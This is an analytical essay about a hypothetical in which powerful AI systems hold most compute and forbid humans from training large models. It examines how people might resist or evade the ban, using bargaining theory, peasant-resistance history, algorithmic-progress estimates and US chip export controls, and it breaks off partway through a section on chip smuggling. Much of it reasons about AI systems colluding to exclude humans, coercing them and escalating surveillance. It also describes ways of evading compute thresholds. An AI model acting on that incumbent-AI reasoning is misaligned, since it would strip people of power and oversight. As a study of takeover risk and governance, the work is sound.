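# Human resistance to being denied AI compute and research, and how it could lead to deeper coercion

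## What it would mean for AI systems to deny humans compute and research

Capability denial means keeping a group from the compute, research or skills it would need to build powerful AI, without conquering the group. Compute is the chips and computer time needed to train and run AI models. States already practise a version of capability denial on one another when they restrict exports of advanced chips. No AI system has ever done it to people, so the evidence about how it might go comes by analogy from cases in which humans denied things to other humans.

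In one hypothetical example, several powerful AI systems, the incumbent AIs, hold nearly all of the world's compute. They are in a stable balance with one another and at peace with humans. They jointly forbid humans from training any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. People keep their governments, their property and the use of older AI systems, but a human laboratory wants to train a model above the limit.

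Incumbent AIs might deny humans compute and research because people who built one powerful AI could build another, and the new one might have different goals and enough ability to claim part of what the incumbents hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) briefly mentions this motive, but as a reason for AIs to wipe out humanity rather than to restrict it. Writers disagree about whether very capable incumbents would need to stop humans from building AI at all.

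### Chips can be counted, knowledge cannot be confiscated

Limits of this kind are usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of computer arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, based on the observation that the total number of these operations used in training largely determines what a model can do. Whoever controls the chips can therefore roughly limit how capable models become.

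Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that shows what such a ceiling might look like if humans imposed it on themselves. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

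Scher and colleagues argue that all of this is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, come from a few suppliers, and are needed in the thousands for frontier work. Inspectors can find the chips by tracing shipments, looking for unusual power consumption and visiting buildings.

Research is harder to deny than compute. Better algorithms let a laboratory reach the same ability with less computation, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then fall below the level at which the draft treaty requires any approval. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

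A limit on compute alone becomes less effective over time. Whoever enforces it can keep lowering the limit, but after enough years they would have to police ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research instead, which they describe as normally a bad idea but necessary in this case.

Inspectors can impound chips, but they can't remove what researchers know or withdraw methods that have been published, so enforcing a research ban means watching people. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, in the hope that this will be bearable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That may be a fair count of today's specialists, but a ban that lasted for decades would also have to cover everyone who could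 learn those skills later. That group is much larger, and monitoring it would be much more intrusive.

Under the draft treaty, the leading members restrict themselves along with everyone else and check each other, and the restrictions are meant to end once researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. In the working case, the incumbent AIs restrict only humans. Nobody inspects the AIs, and they have no obvious reason to set an end date.

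Denial of either sort falls short of conquest. A conqueror takes over government, land and property, whereas a group under capability denial keeps these and loses one line of action. It also keeps some means of fighting back, which is why bargaining theory is relevant. The boundary can blur, though, because enforcing a ban that people ignore takes coercion, meaning force or the threat of harm. Even the human draft allows its members to disrupt a forbidden project if diplomacy and sanctions fail.

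### The bargaining model of conflict

The laboratory and the incumbents would both lose something by fighting, and negotiators can set a limit on computation at any level, so one might expect the two sides to settle. Political scientists have a standard explanation of why parties in this position sometimes fight anyway. It goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which starts from the observation that war is wasteful whoever wins. If both sides know this beforehand, they should be able to find an agreement that avoids the waste and gives each of them at least what it could expect from fighting.

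In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. He imagines two sides, A and B, in dispute over a pot of resources of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what remains. On average, A gets *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

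Suppose the chances are even and fighting destroys 20% of the resources. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the resources from war. Any split that gives each side at least 0.4 is at least as good for both as war, so A's acceptable share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein's text misprints the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's expectation from war and would shrink the range to the single point 0.4. It should be 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is 0.6 here.) The width of the corrected range always equals *d*, the fraction of resources that war destroys, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

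In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than a fight.

A party's fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what it would have if bargaining failed. In Goldstein's example, each side's fallback is 0.4. Leverage is whatever makes the other side better off agreeing than not, and it can be something the other side needs from you or harm you could do to it. Humans in the working case might have both kinds, since they could damage data centres and might run power stations and factories that the incumbents depend on. Goldstein recommends more trade between humans and AIs partly because each side would then lose more if peace broke down.

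Losing leverage worsens the deals humans can get. Suppose humans are side A and have a 30% chance of winning instead of 50%, with the same destruction. Their fallback drops to 0.24 and the incumbents' rises to 0.56, so the human share acceptable to both sides now runs from 0.24 to 0.44. This range is as wide as before but lower, and the incumbents would no longer accept an even split.

If the ban leaves humans with a share worth more than they could expect to get by fighting, open war would be irrational for them, however much they resent the ban. But the bargaining model includes only war and agreement, and a laboratory could instead pretend to comply and train its AI in secret.

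### Why the two sides might not settle

Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties miss a deal that would suit them both. (He considered a third, disputes over things that nobody can divide, and thought it less convincing, because parties can usually trade across issues or pay each other compensation.)

The first is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, so they may disagree about who would win. A deal is still possible if both are only slightly too optimistic. If each side in Goldstein's example puts its own chances at 60%, each expects 0.48 from war, and some split can satisfy both because the two figures sum to less than 1. At 70%, each expects 0.56, the sum exceeds 1, and no split can satisfy both.

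Talking does not easily solve this problem, because a laboratory with a secret store of chips gains by hiding it from inspectors, and a laboratory with no such store may gain by hinting that it has one. The incumbents therefore have reason to discount what either says. Goldstein thinks the problem would be unusually bad between humans and AIs, because test scores cannot be converted into chances of victory, the two sides have never fought before, and they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects humans to be overconfident. People who think of AI systems as docile tools may put their own chance of winning at 100%, which would lead them to believe their fallback is worth 0.8. If the incumbents correctly put the odds at even, they will insist on at least 0.4, and no split will satisfy both sides.

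The second reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. This can happen even if everyone has the same information. The problem is most severe when the two sides are negotiating over something that is itself a source of power, as in Powell's (2006) example of the Golan Heights in 1967. A dispute over permission to train larger models looks like another such case.

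These two obstacles might be lower between AIs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list uncertainty and the inability to commit among the major causes of costly conflict, and suggest that advanced AI systems could have new ways to make binding promises and to let others see how they reason. They add that most results in this area are still theoretical. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, goes much further. It claims that superintelligent systems could base their cooperation on reading each other's code, which humans cannot do reliably, so twenty such systems with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. *AGI Ruin* asserts this more than it derives it, but the claim gives a reason why a peace among AIs need not include people as partners.

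### How unequal the two sides can be

The argument from code-reading is in some tension with the bargaining model. It concerns superintelligence, while Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. He compares the position of the stronger systems to that of a person stepping on an ant-hill.

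His reason is that the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens. If humans have a 1% chance of winning and fighting destroys only 1% of the resources, humans can expect just under 1% of the original resources from fighting, and the incumbents would rationally concede at most just under 2%. The algebra still works at these values, but humans have almost nothing to bargain with, and a small error or whim on the incumbents' part would matter more than the bargaining.

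A joint ban could therefore work only in a middle range of AI ability, where AIs coordinate well enough to enforce it but would still lose a lot by fighting humans. This combination is conceivable, since Goldstein describes routes to AI cooperation that need no superhuman insight into code, such as online polling, pooled digital money, and cyberattacks on systems that break the rules. Goldstein calls the middle range wide, but he also argues that AI abilities may rise suddenly and that AI systems may speed up their own improvement. If he is right, the world could pass through the middle range quickly.

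While the denial lasts, one danger is a chain of steps that each make the next easier. The incumbents deny humans compute and research. Some people resist by opposing the denial or reducing its effect, and much of this resistance is hidden evasion. Because the incumbents cannot tell who is evading, they monitor everyone more closely. This uncovers the spare chips, private research and unknown strengths that had made a fight with humans risky, so humans lose leverage. The incumbents can then deny them more at less risk to themselves.

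The bargaining model does not make this inevitable. Monitoring also reduces private information, one of the two main reasons deals fail, and incumbents who could see that a laboratory had nothing to hide might be content to leave the limit where it was. Inspection can make a settlement easier to reach while leaving humans with less leverage to negotiate good terms.

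## How people resist and evade a ban on building AI

Resistance is any action by the denied group that opposes the denial or reduces its effect. A march outside a data centre counts even if it achieves nothing, because the marchers mean to oppose the ban. Inventing a way to train models with less compute also counts, since it makes the limit less effective whether or not the inventor had the ban in mind.

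Not everyone defines resistance so broadly. Hollander and Einwohner (2004), in *Conceptualizing Resistance*, reviewed the scattered literature and found that writers disagree mainly about whether resistance has to be intentional and whether other people have to recognise it as resistance. The broad definition suits this subject because the incumbents would have reason to care about anything that weakens the ban, intended or not. Its drawback is that it groups protesters with people who are simply doing their jobs.

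The possible actions differ in whether people act openly or in secret, and in whether they want to end the ban or get around it.

| | To end the ban | To get round it |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Protest, legal challenge, strikes, refusing inspection | Moving to a place that does not enforce the ban, getting more from permitted compute |
| **Hidden** | Anonymous sabotage, deliberate slow work by people who help enforce the ban | Secret stockpiles of chips, secret research, concealed training runs |

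Evasion is the bottom right-hand box. Some actions can move between boxes, since a saboteur may want publicity or may want to stay unknown.

Protest and lawsuits could still have some effect, because people in the working case keep their governments. No human court could compel the incumbents to do anything, but a court could rule on whether human officials may help enforce the ban. People might also try to escape the ban by moving, but if the incumbents act jointly, there may be nowhere to go unless one of them enforces it less strictly than the others.

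People could secretly stockpile chips before the ban or smuggle them afterwards, but large computations would need either many chips or a lot of time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, about the most their draft treaty would leave unmonitored, take around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, reaching the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ would take almost two years. Secret research needs much less equipment, at least until someone wants to test an idea at scale.

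### Peasants and laboratories

The classic account of hidden resistance is *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), by the political scientist James Scott. Scott thought historians paid too much attention to rebellions, which are rare and usually fail, and too little to the ways powerless people resist the rest of the time, such as working slowly, feigning ignorance, pilfering, deserting and pretending to comply. His evidence came from a Malaysian rice-growing village of 74 households, which he called Sedaka and studied from 1978 to 1980. Combine harvesters had recently arrived in the region and cut poor families' earnings from paid work in the rice fields by nearly half.

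*Everyday forms of peasant resistance*, an article drawn from the same fieldwork, describes how people fought back. Across the region, small groups wrecked combines at night. Neighbours told the police they knew nothing, and nobody was prosecuted. In one village, the sabotage and rumours of violence kept the machines out for three full seasons. In Sedaka, women who transplanted rice seedlings tried to boycott the farmers who had hired combines. They never announced it and said only that they were too busy to come yet. After two weeks, six large farmers began arranging for outside labourers, and the boycott collapsed. Poor men also stole perhaps 20 to 25 sacks of rice in a season, less than 1% of the harvest, and the owners were too afraid of further thefts to go to the police.

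Scott says that such methods rarely do more than slightly reduce exploitation. But they need almost no organisation, and many small acts can together have a large effect. His best example is the Russian army in 1917. Soldiers deserted because they were hungry and wanted a share of the land that peasants were seizing at home, and their desertion destroyed the state's main instrument of repression.

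AI laboratories would find it harder to resist in these ways. Each deserter weakens an army a little, but a hundred laboratories with 16 hidden chips each cannot readily combine them into one large training run. Research into decentralised training could change that, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives it as an example of work that an agreement might prohibit because it would endanger verification. AI specialists are also few and fairly easy to identify, whereas Scott's saboteurs could hide in a village that protected them.

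Incumbents would also have less reason than rich farmers to overlook small evasions. A rich farmer can tolerate losing one sack in a hundred, but incumbents who catch 99 out of 100 secret projects may not be able to tolerate the one they miss if it produces a rival.

Scott's account fits better for the people enforcement depends on. If the incumbents need human inspectors, customs officers and electricians, these people can work slowly and overlook things, and their small omissions add up. They can do this only while the incumbents need them. The transplanters had bargaining power because farmers could not yet plant without them, and they lost it when outside labour arrived. The combine harvesters had a broader effect. According to Scott, large farmers now profited more by ignoring and replacing the poor than by exploiting them, so the poor had fewer chances to bargain at all. The machines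 also reduced theft, because a farmer could bring in his whole crop in a day and leave no sacks in the field overnight.

### Substitution, and better algorithms on the same chips

When something is banned, people often turn to a more concentrated form of it. Econlib's *Nothing New Thing Under the Sun* describes how drinkers in the United States switched from bulky, weak drinks such as beer to compact, strong ones during Prohibition. The economist Richard Cowan, who called this the iron law of prohibition, wrote in a 1986 essay that "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become" (quoted in Undark, 2023).

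Smuggling makes strong drugs cheaper relative to weak ones. Suppose a weak version of a drug costs $10 a package and a strong version costs $20, and the risk of smuggling adds $10 to the price of each. The strong version used to cost twice as much as the weak one and now costs only one and a half times as much ($30 against $20), so buyers shift towards it. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. *The Opioids of the Masses* (Peterson and Wood, 2023) uses it to predict that stricter enforcement will make illicit opioids stronger. Many people who promote the iron law of prohibition also campaign against prohibition (Cowan later ran a marijuana-reform organisation), which is a reason to trust the price mechanism more than the claim that it amounts to a law.

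The AI equivalent of potency is how much a laboratory can get out of each chip. If every hidden chip carries the same risk of discovery, a laboratory has reason to hide its best chips and run the most efficient methods on them. The parallel is loose, because a smuggler can switch to spirits that already exist, while a laboratory has to invent better algorithms. A ban might also add little to the incentive, since AI companies already had strong reasons to want efficient algorithms.

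Still, efficiency has been improving fast without any ban, and this could weaken a fixed limit on computation. Researchers use the term effective compute for physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, fixed hardware yields *g*ᵗ times as much effective compute after *t* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate by putting the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale. Its main estimate for *g* is about 6, with a range from 2 to 50. At a factor of 6, the same chips would do the work of 36 times as many after two years. A training run just under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would then match one of 3.6 × 10²⁵ with today's methods, about nine times the computation behind DeepSeek-R1.

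Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are very different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an evidence review from the research group where several of the Rosetta Stone authors work, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, but acknowledges that its author might give a different number on another day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, but measures only how quickly laboratories can cheaply reproduce an ability that some model already has. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates, focusing mainly on the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5 times a year.

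| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute from the same hardware after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5 to 7.5) | 6× (2 to 57) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (2 to 50) | 36× (4 to 2,500) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2 to 50) | 100× (4 to 2,500) |
| MIRI, catching up only | 60× | 3,600× |

All of these rates come from years when laboratories were buying more chips and hiring more people, so there is a serious problem with applying them to a group under a ban.

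*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra computation the models then needed. At small scale, all the improvements they could find made training less than 100 times more efficient, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as computation grows, the larger being the switch to the transformer. In small models, that switch gave roughly the sevenfold gain mentioned earlier, but the researchers put it at about 77 times for the largest budgets of 2017. A group whose compute stops growing would miss much of this kind of progress, while the incumbents, who have most of the chips, would benefit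 from it.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at around 10¹⁸ operations but the conclusions extend to 10²³, and it suspects that much of the progress came from better training data. People under a ban could use the older AI systems they still have to produce such data, or to train smaller copies of those systems, a technique called distillation. One early example needed only 3% of the original model's training computation and kept 97% of its abilities. But distillation mostly reduces the computation needed for existing abilities, and would not by itself give humans a model better than the ones they were copying.

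The second difficulty is a shortage of researchers. Tadepalli reports that research staff at leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On his central estimate, each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, so a 36-fold gain would require cumulative research to grow about 28-fold. Two years of secret work by a scattered community would fall far short of that unless AI systems did most of the work. In his simulations of AI-driven research on fixed hardware, progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of cases, though he avoids calling this figure a probability. His model also leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, which the incumbents would be restricting.

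So 36 times is better read as what might happen if the incumbents capped hardware but left research alone. If they also restricted research, a factor closer to the table's lowest estimate, about six, seems more likely. Even then, they would have to lower the limit or accept more capable models built by humans. Scher and colleagues expected this, so they set their ceiling low partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and they want inspectors to watch medium-sized runs so that the ceiling can be adjusted.

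### Four hard cases

Suppose a mathematician publishes a more efficient training method but trains no AI herself. If she only wants to solve a problem, she is not resisting under Scott's definition, which requires an intention to resist a claim made by those in power. She is resisting under the definition used here, because everyone with a chip can now do more with it and nobody can withdraw the method. Of the four, she is arguably the greatest long-term threat to the limit. But the incumbents can use the method too, and if it works best at large scale, they gain more from it than humans do. They would worry more if one laboratory had made the same discovery and kept it secret.

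Next, a hospital trains a model above the limit to design drugs. This clearly breaks the rule, though the hospital has no dispute with the incumbents and a model that only predicts how molecules behave does not compete with anyone. But the limit counts operations regardless of their purpose, and the hospital now has hardware and staff that could train something more general. An exemption for medicine would solve the problem for an honest hospital, but it would also give every other laboratory a reason to claim to be a hospital.

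The group that only refuses inspection is the opposite of the mathematician. Its members openly intend to resist, but they may own nothing more dangerous than an office computer, in which case their refusal adds nothing to human AI capability. It still keeps the incumbents uncertain, because a group that objects to inspection on principle and a group with a basement full of chips would both refuse.

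The last group builds a weapon that could destroy data centres. Building it takes no forbidden compute and may not break any rule of the ban. This is resistance if the group wants to force the incumbents to lift the ban, but not if it built the weapon to deter a neighbouring state. The incumbents face the same danger in both cases. The weapon is the most immediate of these threats because it could do damage now, while a new training method could do so only after years of work by other people.

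The effects of people's actions in these cases differ from their intentions for ordinary reasons. Knowledge spreads to people its author never met, equipment outlasts the project that bought it, and people often have several motives at once. Scott makes the last point about English poachers in the eighteenth century, who may have been contesting the gentry's claim to wild game but just as surely wanted rabbit to eat. He infers intentions from patterns of behaviour, and admits that his evidence about the rice thieves is not conclusive. Incumbents would have to make similar guesses about intent. They would miss the mathematician if they punished people according to intent, but punishing according to effect would also catch people who meant no harm.

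### When people would comply

Most people would have no reason to resist, because few have ever wanted to train a large model. James Scott thought something similar explained why there was so little open protest in Sedaka, a Malaysian village. Rents rose and tenants lost their land a few at a time, so each case looked like private misfortune. The combine harvester hurt many families at once, and it provoked the closest thing to open defiance. A ban might meet little protest if it affected only a few thousand specialists, but it would probably meet more if it took away AI tools people already used for their work.

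Incumbents can also win compliance by providing benefits. Before the machines came, rich farmers in Sedaka held feasts and gave loans and gifts to keep the goodwill of workers they needed. A poor man named Hassan told Scott he kept silent when an employer paid him less than the expected wage because he might need to ask the same employer for work again. Incumbents could provide benefits on a far larger scale, such as medicines or income, and people who depended on these would hesitate to risk them by defying the ban. But the farmers became less generous once they no longer needed the workers, so people may not be able to rely on the incumbents' gifts either.

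Fear works too, within limits. After a demonstration over rice prices in the state capital in 1980, the authorities arrested opposition figures, and many villagers told Scott that fear of arrest kept them quiet. But he also cites the historian Richard Cobb on conscription in France after the Revolution and under Napoleon. Whole districts hid young men who had deserted or never reported for duty, and a much larger rural police force slowed the losses only for a time. (Whether repression also creates new opposition is a separate question, and the historical record on it comes later.)

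It is harder to tell from the outside whether people see a ban as legitimate. Scott argues that people can conform without consenting, because daily necessity and the threat of punishment are enough to explain what they do. A lack of open resistance in laboratories would therefore not show that researchers accept the ban. But Scott's evidence comes from a single village and does not show that legitimacy makes no difference. It may matter a good deal to researchers, many of whom want to publish and to do work that their society approves of. A ban they considered fair could discourage them even where they could easily evade it. Some people already want humanity to stop building more powerful AI and might welcome a limit whoever set it. However, the incumbents' ban binds only humans, and a scientist who would accept a restriction on everyone may see no reason to respect one that the enforcers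 do not apply to themselves.

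## Why evasion leads to closer monitoring, with chip export controls as the test

When people evade a ban in secret, the incumbents enforcing it might learn that someone has trained a model above the limit, perhaps because the model turns up in use, without learning who trained it or on which chips. To find out, they have to monitor more closely, and the evaders then look for something the new checks don't cover.

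An enforcer might plausibly start by counting chips, then check where they are, then what they compute, then monitor research, and finally monitor people in general. It could skip a step, or stop if it decides the remaining evasion is too small to matter. But each time it closes a gap, it learns more about people who were not evading anything.

### From counting chips to watching people

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for the early steps, which it calls compute security. The plan is for governments that want to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and it would treat the chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. The resulting register would show which companies, universities and hospitals have bought computing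 power, and how much.

A register that is accurate on the day of a sale can be wrong a month later. A data centre in Singapore might buy chips under a valid licence and send them on to China, or an owner might declare working chips broken and sell them. So Hendrycks and colleagues add checks on location, including visits by inspectors, tamper-evident cameras in data centres and supervised disposal of old chips. Chips could also report their own position. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a landmark computer within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Response times to several landmarks would locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to tell whether it is in the right country. Even an honest owner would be disclosing where its machines are at all times, and the cameras would also record the people who work in its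 data centres.

An evader can get round this by leaving the chips where the register puts them and renting them to someone else. The enforcer then has to find out what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need regular permission to keep running, connect only to approved chips, and cannot switch from running models to training them without authorisation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a stricter system in the technical appendices to Keep the Future Human, beginning with *Appendix A*. Any cluster able to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100 chips, would report its activity to a remote "governor" and need its permission to do more. Aguirre would also count the computation behind a larger model towards the total for any model distilled from it. That stops laboratories from avoiding the limit by copying an existing system, but only if the enforcer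 can trace where their training data came from. A drug company would therefore have to reveal its projects as well as its hardware.

Thresholds still leave room for evasion. A cluster of 900 H100s would fall below the threshold for Aguirre's remote governor, yet at full speed it could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months, the size at which he would require developers to register a training run. A laboratory could also split a run between several small clusters, or use better algorithms to reduce the computation it needs.

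Once good ideas can replace chips, the enforcer has reason to watch research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state might do this covertly to a rival. A single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies, and states could collect information on what individual scientists do at work. They rank spying on developers' messages, devices and offices as the mildest hostile action, below sabotage. Such spying would still expose unpublished ideas and private conversations among people who have nothing to do with forbidden projects.

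A researcher can respond by leaving the laboratory and working alone without publishing. The enforcer can then no longer find builders by watching institutions and has to search the general population, where builders are extremely rare.

### Why nearly everyone the test flags would be innocent

Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are secretly building forbidden AI. The incumbents have a test that catches 99% of builders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 builders and about 8 million innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is a builder is

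990 / (990 + 8,000,000) ≈ 0.00012,

or roughly one in 8,000. The test is very accurate, but innocent people outnumber builders by 8 million to one, and a tiny error rate applied to billions of people swamps the true finds. For even half of the flagged people to be builders, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 8 million.

Incumbents who punished everyone the test flagged would punish 8,000 innocent people for each builder. To avoid that, they would need a second check. An equally accurate second test, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would leave 980 builders and 8,000 innocent people flagged, so about one in nine of those flagged would be a builder. A third such test would leave 970 builders and 8 innocent people.

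In theory, repeated checks therefore work very well if their errors are unrelated. But a test for unusual electricity use will flag animation studios and cryptocurrency miners, and a second test for waste heat will flag them again. To get unrelated errors, the enforcer needs a different kind of evidence, such as what is inside the building, what its owner writes in private messages or what colleagues say under questioning. Even an enforcer with no ill will towards innocent people would be drawn to these methods, because it would use them to clear those people.

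The incumbents would also mistakenly clear some builders at each check, about 30 of the original 1,000 by the end of the third. If they fear that even one builder's success could produce a rival, they may prefer to keep flagged people under watch indefinitely. If they repeated the first test every year, with errors that fell on different people each time, they would flag some 80 million innocent people within a decade.

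The incumbents could improve the odds less intrusively by testing only people with the necessary skills. If they knew that only 100,000 people had those skills, and that all the builders were among them, the same test would flag 990 builders and just 99 innocent people. But they would need a register of everyone with those skills, and would have to update it as more people learned them.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another method, which they call speculative. An AI inspector could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying. The enforcer would learn very little about innocent people from a second check of this kind. In the working case, though, the inspector would belong to the enforcers or answer to them, and humans would have to trust it to report nothing else.

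### What it would cost to watch everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that a future invention might let a small group, or even one person, devastate civilisation with easily obtained materials. He argues that preventing disaster could then require policing good enough to stop almost any individual. He does not claim that such an invention is certain to come.

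To show what this policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can contact the wearer or send a response team. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical future price, not his estimate of the cost in 2019.

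False alarms would not make the system unaffordable either. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of people each day, reviewing those 8 million cases at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 full-time officers.

The main criticism is that such a system could be more dangerous than the threat it guards against. Whoever controlled it could find and stop any opposition, including to the system itself, so a takeover or a serious mistake might become permanent. Bostrom acknowledges the risk, and in his illustration both people and software watch the officers for abuse. Humans under a ban might have no such safeguard, because the watchers would be the incumbent AIs, which nobody inspects.

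### United States chip controls since October 2022

The United States has tried to deny China advanced AI chips since October 2022, which makes its controls a useful test of whether evasion leads to closer monitoring. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The amount of checking has not always risen and fallen with access to chips.

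| Date | Change | Access to chips | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | More |
| October 2023 | More types of chip, and licences for more countries | Tighter | More |
| December 2024 | Wider control of goods made abroad with US technology | Tighter | More |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the "AI Diffusion Rule", and new checks for chip factories | Tighter on paper | More |
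| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter | Little change |
| May 2025 | End of plans to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser | Less, but new guidance on diversion |
| July to August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Little change |
| September 2025 | Restrictions extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Tighter | More |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the rule on subsidiaries | Looser | Less |
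| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser | More |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter | More |

Officials were thinking about evasion from the beginning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the 2022 rules took effect so fast because six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

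The October 2023 rules responded to workarounds more directly. They stopped testing how fast chips communicate and tested performance density instead, which brought less capable chips under the controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the rules also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were routing purchases through other places.

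However, these rules came before the largest smuggling operations, as far as anyone outside government can tell. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that large operations were running by early 2024. So the 2023 rules cannot have been a response to smuggling on that scale. Tighter rules probably helped cause it by cutting off legal supply.

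Renting was a different kind of workaround because it was generally legal for years. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel describes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of several American cloud companies. He adds that Malaysia was building data centres very quickly, many of them for Chinese firms. The Diffusion Rule would have limited such projects by setting chip quotas for countries, but the Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

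The administration addressed the problem again in November 2026 with a rule that checks the customer instead of the chip. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so customers cannot avoid the limit by spreading work across them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips installed long ago can need new permission if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer.

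Under this rule, checks aimed at evaders also affect other people. Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers that if a data centre will not share this information, the law presumes that they know of a forbidden use. A data centre that refuses for the sake of its customers' privacy is therefore treated like one that is hiding a forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, but according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter must report the arrangement, so officials still have to learn something about what the chips compute. WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau has legal authority for all of this, since the Bureau had previously advised that selling computing time was outside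 its remit.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a much higher median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

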